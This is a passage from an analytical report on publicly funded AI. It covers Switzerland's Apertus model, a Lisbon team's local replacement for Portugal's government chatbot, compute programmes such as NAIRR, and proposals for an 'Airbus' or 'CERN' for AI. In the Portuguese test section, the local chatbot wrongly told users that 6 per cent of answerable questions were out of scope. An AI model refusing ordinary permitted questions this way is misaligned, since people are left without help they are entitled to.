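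Much of the paper is a list of things that went wrong. Other scientists' jobs slowed down the shared storage. A bug first reported in 2022 kept crashing machines, and the operating system filled the chips' memory with copies of files and failed to clear them. In the network, small control messages got stuck behind heavy traffic. Engineers fixed or worked around each problem. The job saved its progress every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed, so that a crash wouldn't lose much. Some of the paper's co-authors work for Nvidia and for HPE, which built the supercomputer. A country that wants to repeat this needs people who can find a fault among thousands of machines, as well as the chips and probably the suppliers' help.

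Switzerland already had the supercomputer, but rental prices give an idea of the cost. Renting 6 million GPU-hours would cost $12 million at an assumed $2 per hour, or $24 million at $4. Even the higher figure is about a seventh of the $170 million that Stanford estimated for Llama 3.1 405B. These figures exclude salaries, data preparation, failed experiments and a smaller 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus. At $2 per hour and the same efficiency, a run the size of Grok 4 would cost nearly $1 billion, though newer chips would reduce that. Almost any rich country could afford $12 million to $24 million, but spending nearly $1 billion would need a vote in parliament and would buy a model comparable to one from 2025.

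A model trained this way can only continue a text, so the team also taught it to follow instructions. They collected example conversations and filtered them for licensing problems, leaked test questions and ideologically sensitive content. Volunteers labelled a sample by hand, and the team used these labels to choose an automatic classifier for the rest. They chose a version of Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The project aimed to give Switzerland an independent model, but it relied on American chips for training and a Chinese model for labelling the conversations. The team could use the Chinese model without asking permission because Alibaba had released the weights.

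The three institutions released Apertus in September 2025 under a licence that allows commercial use. EPFL's launch announcement, *Apertus*, presented the model as a building block for chatbots, translation systems and educational tools.

Version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026. The team continued training the existing models, adding 2 trillion tokens for the larger one and 4 trillion for the smaller. By the same formula, the larger model's update took about 13 per cent of the original computation. Apertus now accepts images and audio, and it can handle about 262,000 tokens at once, four times as many as before. Developers can also switch on a mode in which it reasons before answering, but it can't call other software in that mode, according to Swiss AI's model documentation, *Apertus v1.5 8B*. This seriously limits its use in agents, which usually alternate between reasoning and using tools.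 The weights are free to download, but people must first log in and share their username and email address.

### How good is it?

In the team's own tests, the first version performed about as well as open-weight models of a similar size. The table gives some of the scores from Swiss AI's *Apertus*, in per cent, for models before any instruction training. ARC consists of school science questions, and XCOPA tests common sense in several languages.

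| Model | Openness | Average of six tests | ARC | XCOPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus 70B | Fully open | 67.5 | 70.6 | 69.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Fully open | 67.7 | 76.2 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Open-weight | 67.3 | 74.4 | 66.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Open-weight | 69.8 | 76.2 | 68.2 |

Apertus had the best XCOPA score of the models the team listed, which fits its unusual mixture of languages. On ARC it scored lower than its own 8-billion-parameter version, which got 72.7. OLMo 2 matched its average score with fewer than half the parameters.

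These averages make Apertus look somewhat better than it is, because all six tests measure fairly basic language understanding and the rivals are models that were already available in 2025. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, an article for Swissinfo, that the larger model is well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, told her that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it launched.

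The Zurich software agency Liip runs ZüriCityGPT, which answers residents' questions about the city. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* describes its 7 August 2026 test of Apertus 1.5 against a recent closed model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. Liip's Josef Kruckenberg told Ibrahim that the Apertus update gave more useful answers and was more likely to indicate when it lacked information. But it still trailed commercial models on what Liip cares about most, whether the sources support every part of an answer. Liip hasn't used Apertus for a client.

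The model does better where its particular strengths matter. The canton of Ticino is moving its automatic translation of official documents to Apertus. The migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in many languages and can't share them freely. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, uses a local copy to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who contradict themselves. AI Singapore built a version for Southeast Asian languages. It chose Apertus because researchers can find out exactly what data the model was trained on.

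Ibrahim reports four million downloads in the first year, and the project's community manager knows of at least 70 outside deployments. The deployments are the better measure, because one developer can download a model many times and never use it.

Whether Apertus is a success depends on the goal. Sieker and colleagues want the world always to have at least one fully open model that comes close to the best proprietary systems. Apertus does not come close, and Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders, said in the release statement from CSCS (2026) that it was "not about competing with frontier models". It works as a trustworthy component for organisations with sensitive documents, but people who want the best available assistant have no reason to leave the private companies for it.

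It also does little to change what kind of AI people build. The Swiss have changed who owns the model and how much outsiders can see of it, but they are developing it in the same direction as everyone else. The team trained version 1.5 to use tools better, and Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) suggests using it for "agent workflows".

### Weights are not a service

A person who downloads Apertus gets a file of numbers, the model's parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the larger model needs 140 gigabytes of memory to load, and the instructions for version 1.5 split it across four chips. Someone then has to keep those chips running, build an interface, connect the model to up-to-date information, watch for abuse and install updates. Copying ordinary open-source software costs almost nothing, but every answer from a model uses electricity and chip time.

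The surrounding software can also cause errors that look like the model's fault. In a test of Apertus, ZüriCityGPT gave a wrong figure for Zurich's population, partly because its search system had failed to find the latest source.

CSCS offers a hosted version to Swiss academics. Everyone else can use the Public AI Inference Utility, which a nonprofit called Public AI launched on the same day as Apertus. Users type questions on its website and get free answers from a model running on a partner's computers. Developers can connect their own programs to it. The service also hosts Alia and EuroLLM, a European multilingual model.

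The utility doesn't own a data centre. It coordinates computing power that others donate, which let it start quickly but also makes it fragile. Its partners include public institutions such as Germany's Jülich Supercomputing Centre, Australia's National Computational Infrastructure and AI Singapore, and the companies Exoscale, Cudo Compute, Intel and Amazon Web Services. Staff from Amazon and Intel also helped build the software that runs the models. The main way for someone outside Switzerland to use a level 6 model therefore depends partly on Amazon, one of the three companies that dominate cloud computing. This dependence makes the service a level 5 on the gradient.

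Donors can leave, so a public service that depends on them can't promise to answer twice as many questions next year. The home page lists the partners but gives no budget or number of users. Without those figures, readers can't tell what an answer costs, or whether the utility is a small public option or a demonstration of one.

Current AI has much more money. The French government started this nonprofit with €100 million at the AI Action Summit in Paris in early 2025. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, Salesforce and Google's DeepMind also contributed, and *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that commitments now exceed $400 million. The nonprofit hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, says the backers expect no financial return, though two of them sell AI products that a free public alternative might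 compete with.

One of its projects, AI Potluck, addresses the problem that ordinary people use products rather than models. AI Potluck's *AI built and owned by the public* describes the aim of assembling an easy-to-use AI product entirely from open-source components. In principle, this would supply the layers between the model and the user's screen that a release like Apertus lacks. The product is still in development, though, and Current AI had only just begun to spend its money in July 2026.

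The $400 million would pay for about 33 training runs the size of Apertus at $2 per GPU-hour, or less than half of one run the size of Grok 4. If the product became popular, answering questions could use up the money faster than training would. A private company can cover the cost of new users by charging them or showing them advertisements, but Current AI would have to find another funder or ration the service.

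### Replacing a government chatbot

Most public services don't need the best model in the world. In *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026), Branco, Gomes and colleagues at the University of Lisbon tested whether a local system could match a commercial one. In January 2025 Portugal's government opened a chatbot on its website, gov.pt, to help people find their way around more than 2,300 public services, including passports and pensions. A large technology company supplies the chatbot. The Lisbon team built a rival on its own machines, working with the state agency responsible for the original.

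The team copied about 2,300 pages from the government's website and indexed them by paragraph. When someone asks a question, the system first looks for related titles, and the language model checks whether the question is about public services. If so, the system retrieves up to three relevant documents and the model writes an answer from them. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a model use information that was not in its training data. The main model was Gervásio 70B, a version of Meta's Llama that the team had trained further on Portuguese. They compressed it to fit in about 48 gigabytes of memory.

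For the test, the team wrote 125 questions that the website could answer and 21 that it couldn't, such as how to claim back the cost of a Tarot reading. They added a wordier version of each question. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, compared every answer with the correct one and scored the similarity from 0 to 5.

| System | Direct questions | Wordy questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gervásio 70B with retrieval | 4.14 | 3.97 |
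| The government's commercial chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Gervásio 70B without retrieval | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B without retrieval | 3.29 | 3.45 |
| Gervásio 8B with retrieval | 2.84 | 2.70 |

The local system roughly matched the commercial one. It refused 98 per cent of a separate set of 61 inappropriate requests, while the commercial chatbot refused all of them. Its typical mistake was excessive caution. For 6 per cent of the answerable questions, it wrongly told people that the question was outside its scope.

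Giving Gervásio the government's documents raised its score on direct questions by 0.61, whereas the extra training in Portuguese had raised the original Llama's score by 0.24. So a government can get much of the benefit from good documents and a good search system, whichever model it uses, as long as the model is more capable than the 8-billion-parameter version, which had poor results.

The load tests are less encouraging. The team used one machine with ten Nvidia L40 chips and measured how long it took to produce 100 tokens, or about 75 English words. With 100 people using the larger model at once, half of them waited 23 seconds or more. With 500 people, half waited at least a minute. The smaller model took about 1 second with 100 people and 9 seconds with 500, but it gave bad answers. A government that wanted both quality and speed would have to buy more machines.

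Branco and colleagues call the system affordable but give no price. Assuming an L40 rents for $1 an hour, ten of them would cost about $88,000 a year. Even several times that would be a small expense for a national government, although staff would probably cost more than the chips.

The experiment has other limits. The scores come from a model related to the winner, which may rate answers higher when they are phrased like its own. The experiment did not test whether members of the public could use the systems to get things done. The local system is sovereign only in where it runs, because it is derived from a Llama model that Meta trained. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against the claim that governments have no practical alternative to renting AI services from the largest companies. On a narrow task using information that was already public, a team of seven researchers came close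 to matching the commercial product.

### The case for more public money

Open-weight models like Llama make such experiments possible, but Tan and colleagues argue that governments can't rely on open source alone. Improving Linux, the open-source operating system, takes little more than a laptop, while improving a large model takes thousands of chips and a record of where the model fails. Private companies collect that record from their own users, but the records for an open model are scattered among everyone who hosts it. Even open-source programmers now often work through private coding agents, so their corrections become training data for the companies that run those agents.

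Download counts suggest that openness alone doesn't attract users. In late January 2026, the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B had 6 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face. Pythia, a fully open family of models from the nonprofit EleutherAI, had 900,000, and OLMo 3 7B had 170,000. Apertus took a year to reach 4 million. The exceptions were models from LAION, a nonprofit that trained them on public supercomputers. Its CLAP model, which links sounds to text, had 14 million monthly downloads, and several of its image models had between 1 and 2 million each.

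Tan and colleagues take LAION as evidence that public infrastructure lets nonprofits match private companies. It is good evidence of this for specialised components but weaker evidence for chatbots, which cost far more to train and which people choose partly because they come with a finished product.

Public money has also been spread across too many projects. European governments and the EU gave supercomputer time to separate models for French, Finnish, Swedish, Italian and Norwegian, among others. These models handled their languages well, but none of the projects had enough compute to build a frontier model. The EU responded with OpenEuroLLM, in which 20 institutions are jointly developing fully open models. They have more than 10 million GPU-hours on four supercomputers, less than twice what Switzerland used for the main training run of one model. Tan and colleagues admit that the results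 so far are unremarkable next to Qwen or DeepSeek. Pooling helps, but Europe would have to pool far more to catch up. Some of the same people have proposed an "Airbus for AI" to pool resources across several countries.

They also admit that open models are often less safe than closed ones, which supporters of open models don't always do. Many are research products that nobody has prepared for public use. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour and monitoring it afterwards take steady funding, which volunteers rarely have. Public money could pay for this work, and public funders could insist on outside audits. But anyone who has the weights could still train the safeguards away, and the developer can't recall copies after release. This may not matter much for a model of Apertus's ability, but it would matter more for the fully open model near the frontier that Sieker and colleagues want.

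Tan and colleagues answer five objections. Perhaps the most natural is that the market already provides good AI cheaply or for free. They reply that a company can withdraw what it gives, citing reports that Llama 4 would be the last of its family and Alibaba's decision in April 2026 to end free access to its coding tool Qwen Code. They give much the same answer to the objection that open models plus commercial hosting already work well enough. This is a good argument for having a fallback, but not for building one at the frontier. If Meta never released another Llama, Portugal could keep using its current copy, though it would become outdated.

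Tan and colleagues cite the download figures in reply to people who expect open source to win by itself, and add that public investment is very unlikely to hurt. That dismisses the possible harm too easily, because supercomputer time that goes to a language model doesn't go to climate research. Others would rather regulate private companies than build public models. Tan and colleagues agree that regulation is necessary but point out that it does little to guarantee anyone access. For example, a law that forbids a company to misuse a migrant's documents doesn't give the Ticino migration office a tool to translate them.

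The last objection is that public AI would be slow, wasteful and open to capture by special interests. Proponents cite GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope, which show that public technology projects can succeed but not how often they do. Their proposal to start with money that governments already spend on AI products is a better answer. A ministry with a commercial chatbot can run a local one beside it for six months, compare their answers and costs, and keep whichever is better. The ministry would lose very little if the trial failed. The same approach can't produce a public frontier model, because no ministry's chatbot budget could cover the billion dollars needed for training.

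## Publicly owned computing capacity

Switzerland could train Apertus because it already owned a supercomputer. Few universities or small companies have access to anything like it, so several governments are buying or renting AI chips and sharing them, which is known as public compute. A government that provides public compute has to decide who can use it, even if it lets them choose their own models.

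The US programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), is useful to follow because its planners published a detailed budget. Congress ordered a plan in 2020, and the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) proposed shared computers, data and training for researchers, students, nonprofits and small businesses. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, launched a pilot in January 2024.

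### From appropriation to replacement

**Appropriation.** The task force asked Congress for $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for computers and other resources. NSF has instead run the pilot on existing programmes and donations. On 29 April 2026 senators from both parties introduced a bill to establish NAIRR in law. It was referred to a committee that day, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists no later action.

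NSF's budget is also uncertain. For 2027 the president requested $4 billion and a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, down from $8.75 billion the year before, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). In Britain, a new government in August 2024 shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessor had promised but, it said, never funded. Ten months later it revived the largest, a supercomputer in Edinburgh, with up to £750 million.

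Under the task force's plan, NAIRR would use "resource providers", such as university computing centres and cloud companies, instead of buying one central machine. Federal agencies would choose the providers, and a separate organisation would connect them. Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* (2023) noted that third parties would own most of the resources.

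In September 2026 NSF gave the connecting job to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, with $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. The task force had expected the work to cost $55–65 million a year. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a listing of the award, says the money can't be spent on infrastructure. NSF has also announced $100 million for up to ten regional hubs, where it will pay for coordination and training and expects states, universities, companies and philanthropists to supply the computing.

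**Siting and power.** The funder often chooses the region and leaves the technical decisions to scientists. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) describes this arrangement at New York's Empire AI. The state put the machine at the University at Buffalo, which has plenty of hydropower and is far from the wealth of New York City. China is also building computing centres in its sparsely populated west to spread the economic benefits. Grid operators and local permit offices can delay or block either kind of plan.

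**Allocation.** An agency can ration computing time by application or by price. NAIRR is free, and new users typically start with a small project to test their code before writing a full proposal, according to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026). The task force wanted agencies to allocate some of the time by quota and peer reviewers to award the rest.

India allocates computing time by price. Under its IndiaAI Mission, private companies supply the chips and the government pays up to 40 per cent of the bill, so approved users pay less than a dollar per GPU-hour. With pricing, applicants don't have to wait for a committee, but those with more money have an advantage. The Senate bill would let NAIRR combine both methods, with a schedule of fees and a free tier.

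*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR had reached about 900 research teams and educators by September 2026. NSF counts more than 800 research projects. Neither figure measures how much computing each user got. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that the NAIRR pilot's first allocations came to at most 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming the chips were never idle. That is about half of what it took to train Apertus, and the pilot divided it among many projects.

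**Replacement.** CSET put the pilot's initial capacity at the equivalent of about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the standard AI chip at the time. But 87.5 per cent of that was in one ageing supercomputer, Summit, which was due to close in October 2024. The pilot's other machines provided the equivalent of about 600 H100s, although more machines have joined since.

The task force had planned for this problem by proposing $750 million of new equipment every two years, with each purchase lasting six years, so that three generations would be running at any time. If each generation does twice as much computing per dollar as the last, the three contribute 1, 2 and 4 units, or 7 in total. If Congress skips the newest purchase, spending on the three generations falls by a third, but capacity is 3 units instead of 7, a loss of more than half.

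### Six programmes

The other large programmes are at very different stages. The figures outside the United States are from 2025 and early 2026.

| Programme | Money promised | Chips and spending | Who gets access | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US: NAIRR | $2.6 billion over six years (proposed, not appropriated) | About 5,000 H100-equivalents in early 2024; $35 million awarded for operations in 2026 | Researchers and educators, free | Pilot becoming permanent |
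| EU: AI factories | About €10 billion for 2021–27, shared with member states | The largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips and cost €500 million, including six years of operation | Researchers, start-ups and small firms, mostly free | 19 sites chosen |
| EU: gigafactories | €20 billion, public and private | None yet; about 100,000 chips planned per site | Not settled | 76 expressions of interest |
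| India: IndiaAI Mission | ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) over five years | About 38,000 chips, owned by private suppliers | Start-ups, researchers and public bodies, at a subsidised price | 20,000 more chips announced |
| UK: AI Research Resource | £300 million in 2023, then about £1 billion more in 2025 | About 5,400 Nvidia chips in Bristol, for £225 million, and 1,000 Intel chips in Cambridge | Researchers and small firms, by application | Twentyfold expansion planned by 2030 |
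| California: CalCompute | No fixed sum | None | Not settled | Plan due by 1 January 2027 |

Promised funding is easier to compare than actual spending, because several budgets often pay for one machine. Where a single budget line exists, it can be much smaller than the amount promised. India set aside ₹2,000 crore for its AI mission in 2025–26 and later cut the estimate to ₹800 crore. It could still offer the most chips in the table because it rents them, but the public will own none of them when the contracts end.

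CalCompute so far exists only as a legal framework. A 2025 state law created a group to design it, preferably as part of the University of California, but the group's work depends on funding from the legislature. Europe's planned gigafactories are the only projects in the table with individual sites on the scale of a private AI company's, and they rely on private investors for much of the cost.

### What $2.6 billion can buy

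The NAIRR proposal works out at about $0.43 billion a year. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, added up the four companies' plans after their first-quarter results. So the yearly cost of the proposed national resource is

$0.43 billion ÷ $725 billion ≈ 0.06 per cent

of what four companies planned to spend in one year. They would get through the entire six-year sum in about 31 hours. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap in research computing, because the companies' money also pays for warehouses, ordinary cloud services and chips that answer customers' questions. Even a tenth of their spending would be about 170 times the NAIRR figure.

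The money would still pay for a lot of research. The $2.25 billion for resources comes to $375 million a year, which at $2 per GPU-hour would rent about 190 million GPU-hours, enough to keep 21,000 chips running all year. In practice it would rent fewer, since the same money has to cover data, software and training. Even the full $375 million would not pay for one training run the size of Grok 4's.

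The task force based its estimate on users rather than models, and calculated that 1,000 users need about $53 million of computing investment, according to HPCwire. That is $53,000 each, or about three chips for a year at $2 per chip per hour. With three chips, a researcher can build a specialised medical model, look for flaws in an open-weight model or test a new training method on a small scale, but can't find out whether the method still works at a thousand times the size.

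NSF officials seem to accept this limit. Ellen Zegura, who runs the agency's computing directorate, expects NSF to be "priced out" of the highest end, according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*. She wants researchers to have wide access to the level below, and thinks they have to stay within "shooting distance" of the top so that a good idea can grow. But the top keeps moving, so a fixed budget that keeps researchers close enough today may not do so in three years.

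NSF can support larger projects by concentrating its money. It is putting $75 million into fully open models for scientists, built by the Allen Institute for AI, and Nvidia is contributing another $77 million, according to NSF. NAIRR's proposed budget could pay for nearly three such projects every year without Nvidia's contribution.

### The Vanderbilt case

Public compute on this scale leaves the dominant companies where they are. Two papers from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator ask for something more ambitious. Sitaraman and Parek sort existing programmes into four approaches:

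- outsourced provision, in which the state contracts with companies or accepts their donations (NAIRR and IndiaAI)
- networked collaboration, in which it funds universities and research institutes (Empire AI and Canada's AI institutes)
- state-corporate fusion, in which it acts through state-owned firms and investment funds (China)
- public options, in which it builds and runs the service itself

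Outsourcing is the fastest option because the machines already exist, but it may entrench the companies that win the contracts and leave officials knowing too little to bargain with them. Networks are good at training people and supporting unprofitable research, but they need steady political support and extensive coordination to rival private companies.

Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, published in 2024, argue for public options, and don't consider NAIRR truly public because it depends on the dominant firms for computing. They want the US government to own data centres, train models on them and hire the staff to do both. They would combine this with rules of the kind that Americans have long applied to railways and telephone companies:

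- Structural separation. A company that owns essential infrastructure may not compete with the businesses that use it. US law once banned railways from owning the coal they carried, since they would have overcharged rival coal companies. Applied to AI, the rule could stop a cloud company from developing models.
- Non-discrimination. Chip makers, cloud companies and model developers would have to serve all customers on equal terms.
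- Limits on foreign ownership, which would vary with how much each layer matters to national security.

A public data centre gives the government an alternative if a supplier overcharges it or refuses to serve it, while the rules protect it in the layers where it still has to buy. Officials who run their own systems should also be better at judging what companies offer them. Sitaraman and Pascal add that companies underinvest in safety research, and they would prefer that, if a dangerous system appears, the first people to deal with it are accountable to the public.

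Sitaraman and Pascal worry most that a supplier might refuse to serve the government over a political disagreement. Something close to this happened in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department moved to drop the company. A government with its own frontier model would not have needed a supplier's permission. Whether that counts for or against public AI depends on how much one trusts the government. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that US agencies have spied on civil rights leaders, and they call for strict privacy rules and independent oversight.

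### Lockwood's objections

Glenn Lockwood worked on government supercomputers as a contractor before moving to the AI industry. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, he annotated the Vanderbilt paper almost line by line, with visible irritation.

Lockwood considers staffing the biggest obstacle. Sitaraman and Pascal expect a "more affordable mission-driven staff", but he replies that no such people exist in AI. He argues that to compete, the government would have to pay some engineers more than it pays the president, and then persuade them to work in a slow organisation that rarely dismisses anyone. The Swiss experience partly supports him. Universities there attracted people able to train a large model, Apertus, but needed engineers from Nvidia and HPE to help keep the machine running.

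He also objects that the government already has a good way of building computers. Contractors run national laboratories such as Oak Ridge for the Department of Energy, and companies such as IBM and HPE build the machines. Agencies have worked like this for decades without making their own chips or writing all their own software. Much of the software for training AI is open source, so the government could simply contribute to it.

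This is a strong case against doing everything in-house, but not much of an argument against public ownership. The machines at Oak Ridge serve public purposes even though a contractor runs them. Lockwood's model is compatible with a much larger NAIRR.

He also asks what happens to a public data centre when Congress can't pass a budget. A private company would not leave its chips idle for weeks. At $2 per GPU-hour, idling 5,000 chips wastes $240,000 a day. If the 43-day federal shutdown in late 2025 had idled that many, it would have wasted about $10 million. Contractors can reduce the risk by continuing to operate on money they already have, as Lockwood's employer did when it kept paying him through a lapse in funding.

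He is blunter about the government training its own frontier models, which he says "just makes no sense" because it's extremely expensive and would mean racing the largest companies in the world. He would rather the government worked with those companies on safety. That work would depend on how much the companies choose to show the government, and Sitaraman and Pascal want to escape that dependence.

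Lockwood is less persuasive on competition. He asks how there can be too little of it when so many people in AI work more than 60 hours a week. Model developers do compete fiercely, but their long hours don't show whether there is enough competition in the layers below them, such as chip manufacturing. Lockwood himself points out that AI chip makers all rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. He is more persuasive when he says that AI companies, unlike a local electricity company, could move to countries without utility-style rules.

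### Chips, clouds and export licences

A publicly owned data centre still depends on a mostly private supply chain. JUPITER, the Bristol machine and Alps all run on Nvidia chips. Public buyers also have to wait behind much bigger customers. FedScoop reports that Nvidia's finance chief said in November 2025 that the clouds were "sold out" and that every recent generation of its chips was in full use.

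Public facilities can use chips from companies other than Nvidia. LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, uses AMD chips, and researchers have trained language models on it. NAIRR offers processors from several smaller companies. A buyer who switches has to adapt software written for Nvidia chips, which takes time and skilled people. A buyer who switches to AMD also still depends on TSMC, which makes AI chips for both companies.

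The US government can restrict who receives the chips, wherever TSMC makes them. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could have bought freely. Most other countries, including Switzerland, Portugal and India, would have been limited to roughly 50,000 advanced chips each up to 2027, with some exceptions. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, two days before companies had to comply.

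The limit would have covered private as well as public buyers, so a government that wanted a large public machine might have had to take chips from its own companies. Alps, with 10,752 chips, would have used about a fifth of Switzerland's share. The rule never took effect, but it showed these countries that Washington could decide how much public compute they have. Chips already installed in Lugano are much safer from export limits than chips on order, though they still need spare parts, software updates and eventually replacement.

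### Sovereignty for sale

The companies that cause this dependence also sell products meant to reduce it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has told governments since at least 2024 that every country should produce its own intelligence, and in August 2025 the company expected more than $20 billion in revenue from "sovereign AI" that financial year. In May 2025 OpenAI began offering to help countries build local data centres and adapt ChatGPT to their languages, and said partner countries would also invest in expanding its American infrastructure. Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud services that keep data in Europe, under the control of staff who live there.

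These products can satisfy privacy law, and a local data centre will keep running if an undersea cable breaks. But US law can require an American company to hand over data that it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. In June 2025 a French senator asked Microsoft France's legal director whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach the US authorities without France's agreement. The director said he could not, though he added that this had not happened.

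One way to judge such an offer is by what the country would have left if the supplier withdrew. If Nvidia stopped selling to Switzerland, the Swiss could keep using Alps until it wore out, and they could run Apertus on other hardware. A country that had bought a local version of ChatGPT would still have a building and perhaps some chips, but it would not have the model.

### Who gets the subsidy?

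Some critics go further and say that public compute mainly helps the dominant firms. Part of the money a government spends on Nvidia chips becomes Nvidia's profit. Donations can also benefit the donor. The NAIRR pilot has offered researchers access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and people who learn on one company's tools may later pay for them. Nvidia is the largest contributor to the Allen Institute project, which will run on Nvidia's machines.

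Donations may also be smaller than they sound. Voltage Park, a cloud company, gave the NAIRR pilot one million H100 GPU-hours, according to NSF. At $2 per hour, the donation is worth $2 million, about a sixth of the main Apertus training run.

Defenders of public compute reply that researchers without it would give up or rent from the same clouds, which usually run on Nvidia chips too. The amounts are also too small to matter much to the sellers. If the whole $0.43 billion a year went to one company, it would be tiny beside the $725 billion that four private customers and rivals plan to spend. Sitaraman and Pascal also expect a government with its own staff and machines to get better prices from contractors, because it can credibly threaten to do the work itself.

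The reply works well for machines that the public owns, because the supplier is paid once and a public body then decides for the next six years who uses the chips and for what. It works less well for donated credits, because the donor can withdraw them and the user comes to depend on the donor. India's subsidies are somewhere in between. They pay rent to private companies, but many of these companies are Indian and may grow into competitors to the American cloud providers.

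In return, a government could also require suppliers to support open software or give large allocations only to teams that publish their models, and it could buy chips from several makers. The publication condition would do the most to change what people build, because without it a start-up can train a closed model on a public computer and then sell itself to Google.

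## A publicly funded frontier laboratory shared by several countries

Training a model the size of Grok 4 on rented chips would cost nearly $1 billion, which is a lot for Switzerland but much less of a burden for ten countries together. Proposals to share the cost are usually named after a European organisation, either Airbus or CERN. An "Airbus for AI" would be a company that sells a product, and a "CERN for AI" would be a research laboratory. The likely members are middle powers, meaning states other than the US and China with substantial money, talent or industry.

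### Airbus for AI

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) starts from the failures of countries that try to develop AI alone. A government may spend $30 million on a public model or $500 million on a data centre, but neither is enough to create a serious competitor to the American and Chinese companies. Backing a private company hasn't worked much better. Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 per cent of the market even in France. A company that has received public support can also be sold to a foreign one, as when the American chip maker AMD bought Silo, a Finnish AI company that had used publicly funded supercomputers.

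They propose a joint "Public AI Company", which would work as follows:

1. Each country picks at least one national entity that is good at some part of the AI stack. It could be a private company, such as Mistral or Canada's Cohere, or a public laboratory, such as the Barcelona Supercomputing Center.
2. The national entities form a joint enterprise. It handles pre-training (the first and usually most expensive stage of training), pools chips and engineers, and sells one product under one brand.
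3. Each national entity adapts the shared model to its own languages and data, runs it in local data centres, and deals with its own citizens and politicians.

In the third step, a Spanish AI company, for example, would own and run a Spanish version of the shared model, just as Iberia owns and flies planes built by Airbus.

Tan and colleagues want to start small, with two laboratories and ten people working for three months. They would use about 100,000 GPU-hours, a sixtieth of the main Apertus run, so the first product would have to be a service built on existing open models. They think it would be a mistake to begin by training a $2 billion frontier model, because good enough open models already exist and public laboratories lack users. The company would have milestones, a plan for closing down if it missed them, and no permanent national quotas. This is sensible advice for a start-up,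 but they estimate the cost of only the first three months and don't explain how the company would get from there to the frontier.

### What the two analogies support

In the late 1960s two American companies, Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, dominated the market for airliners. France and Germany, and later Britain and Spain, set up Airbus to compete with them and divided the work, with Britain making the wings and Spain the tails. Airbus shows that governments with rival industries can build a joint company that beats American incumbents. It didn't have to make every part itself, and its first aircraft, the A300, entered service with engines from General Electric.

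The analogy is weaker on customers. Airlines were few and often state-owned, so governments could more or less guarantee orders, whereas hundreds of millions of people choose a chatbot for themselves. An airliner also sells for decades, while a model is out of date within a year. And a public laboratory has to compete with Chinese models that are free to download, a problem aircraft makers never had. Tan and colleagues admit most of this in an appendix.

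Airbus is a precedent for setting up a company, not for cooperation in general. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) contrasts it with Gaia-X, a European cloud computing project that never produced a competitor to the American cloud providers. Airbus had its own balance sheet, responsibility for delivering aircraft, and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X had a standards association, little capital, and no product that any one party had to deliver.

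CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a precedent for a publicly funded laboratory shared by several countries. Twelve European states founded it in 1954. Its members pay roughly in proportion to their national incomes, and its founding convention requires it to publish its results and stay out of military work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a CERN for AI in 2017. In the usual version of the idea, governments would pay for a large shared computer and for researchers who publish what they find. People have since used the phrase more loosely, and in February 2025 the European Commission applied it to the planned gigafactories, which are data centres.

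Tan and colleagues grant that such a laboratory would create public value and protect sovereignty, but they say it would have the wrong incentives for making a product and too little access to capital. Those problems matter only if the laboratory is meant to make a product. A company competing with ChatGPT has to make something that ChatGPT's users would switch to, whereas a research laboratory could work on safety, or on kinds of AI that companies neglect, and so might change what people build.

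CERN shows that states will pay for decades for a machine that none of them could afford alone, but it doesn't show that they can win a race. CERN has no commercial rivals, and it could still have discovered the Higgs boson two years later. Its practice of publishing everything is also harder to defend when the result is a model that can break into computers. A frontier AI laboratory would also cost more than CERN, whose yearly budget is less than $2 billion.

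A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it in an evening, whereas Boeing couldn't take back a plane it had sold. This difference strengthens the case for a joint laboratory.

### The suspension of Fable 5

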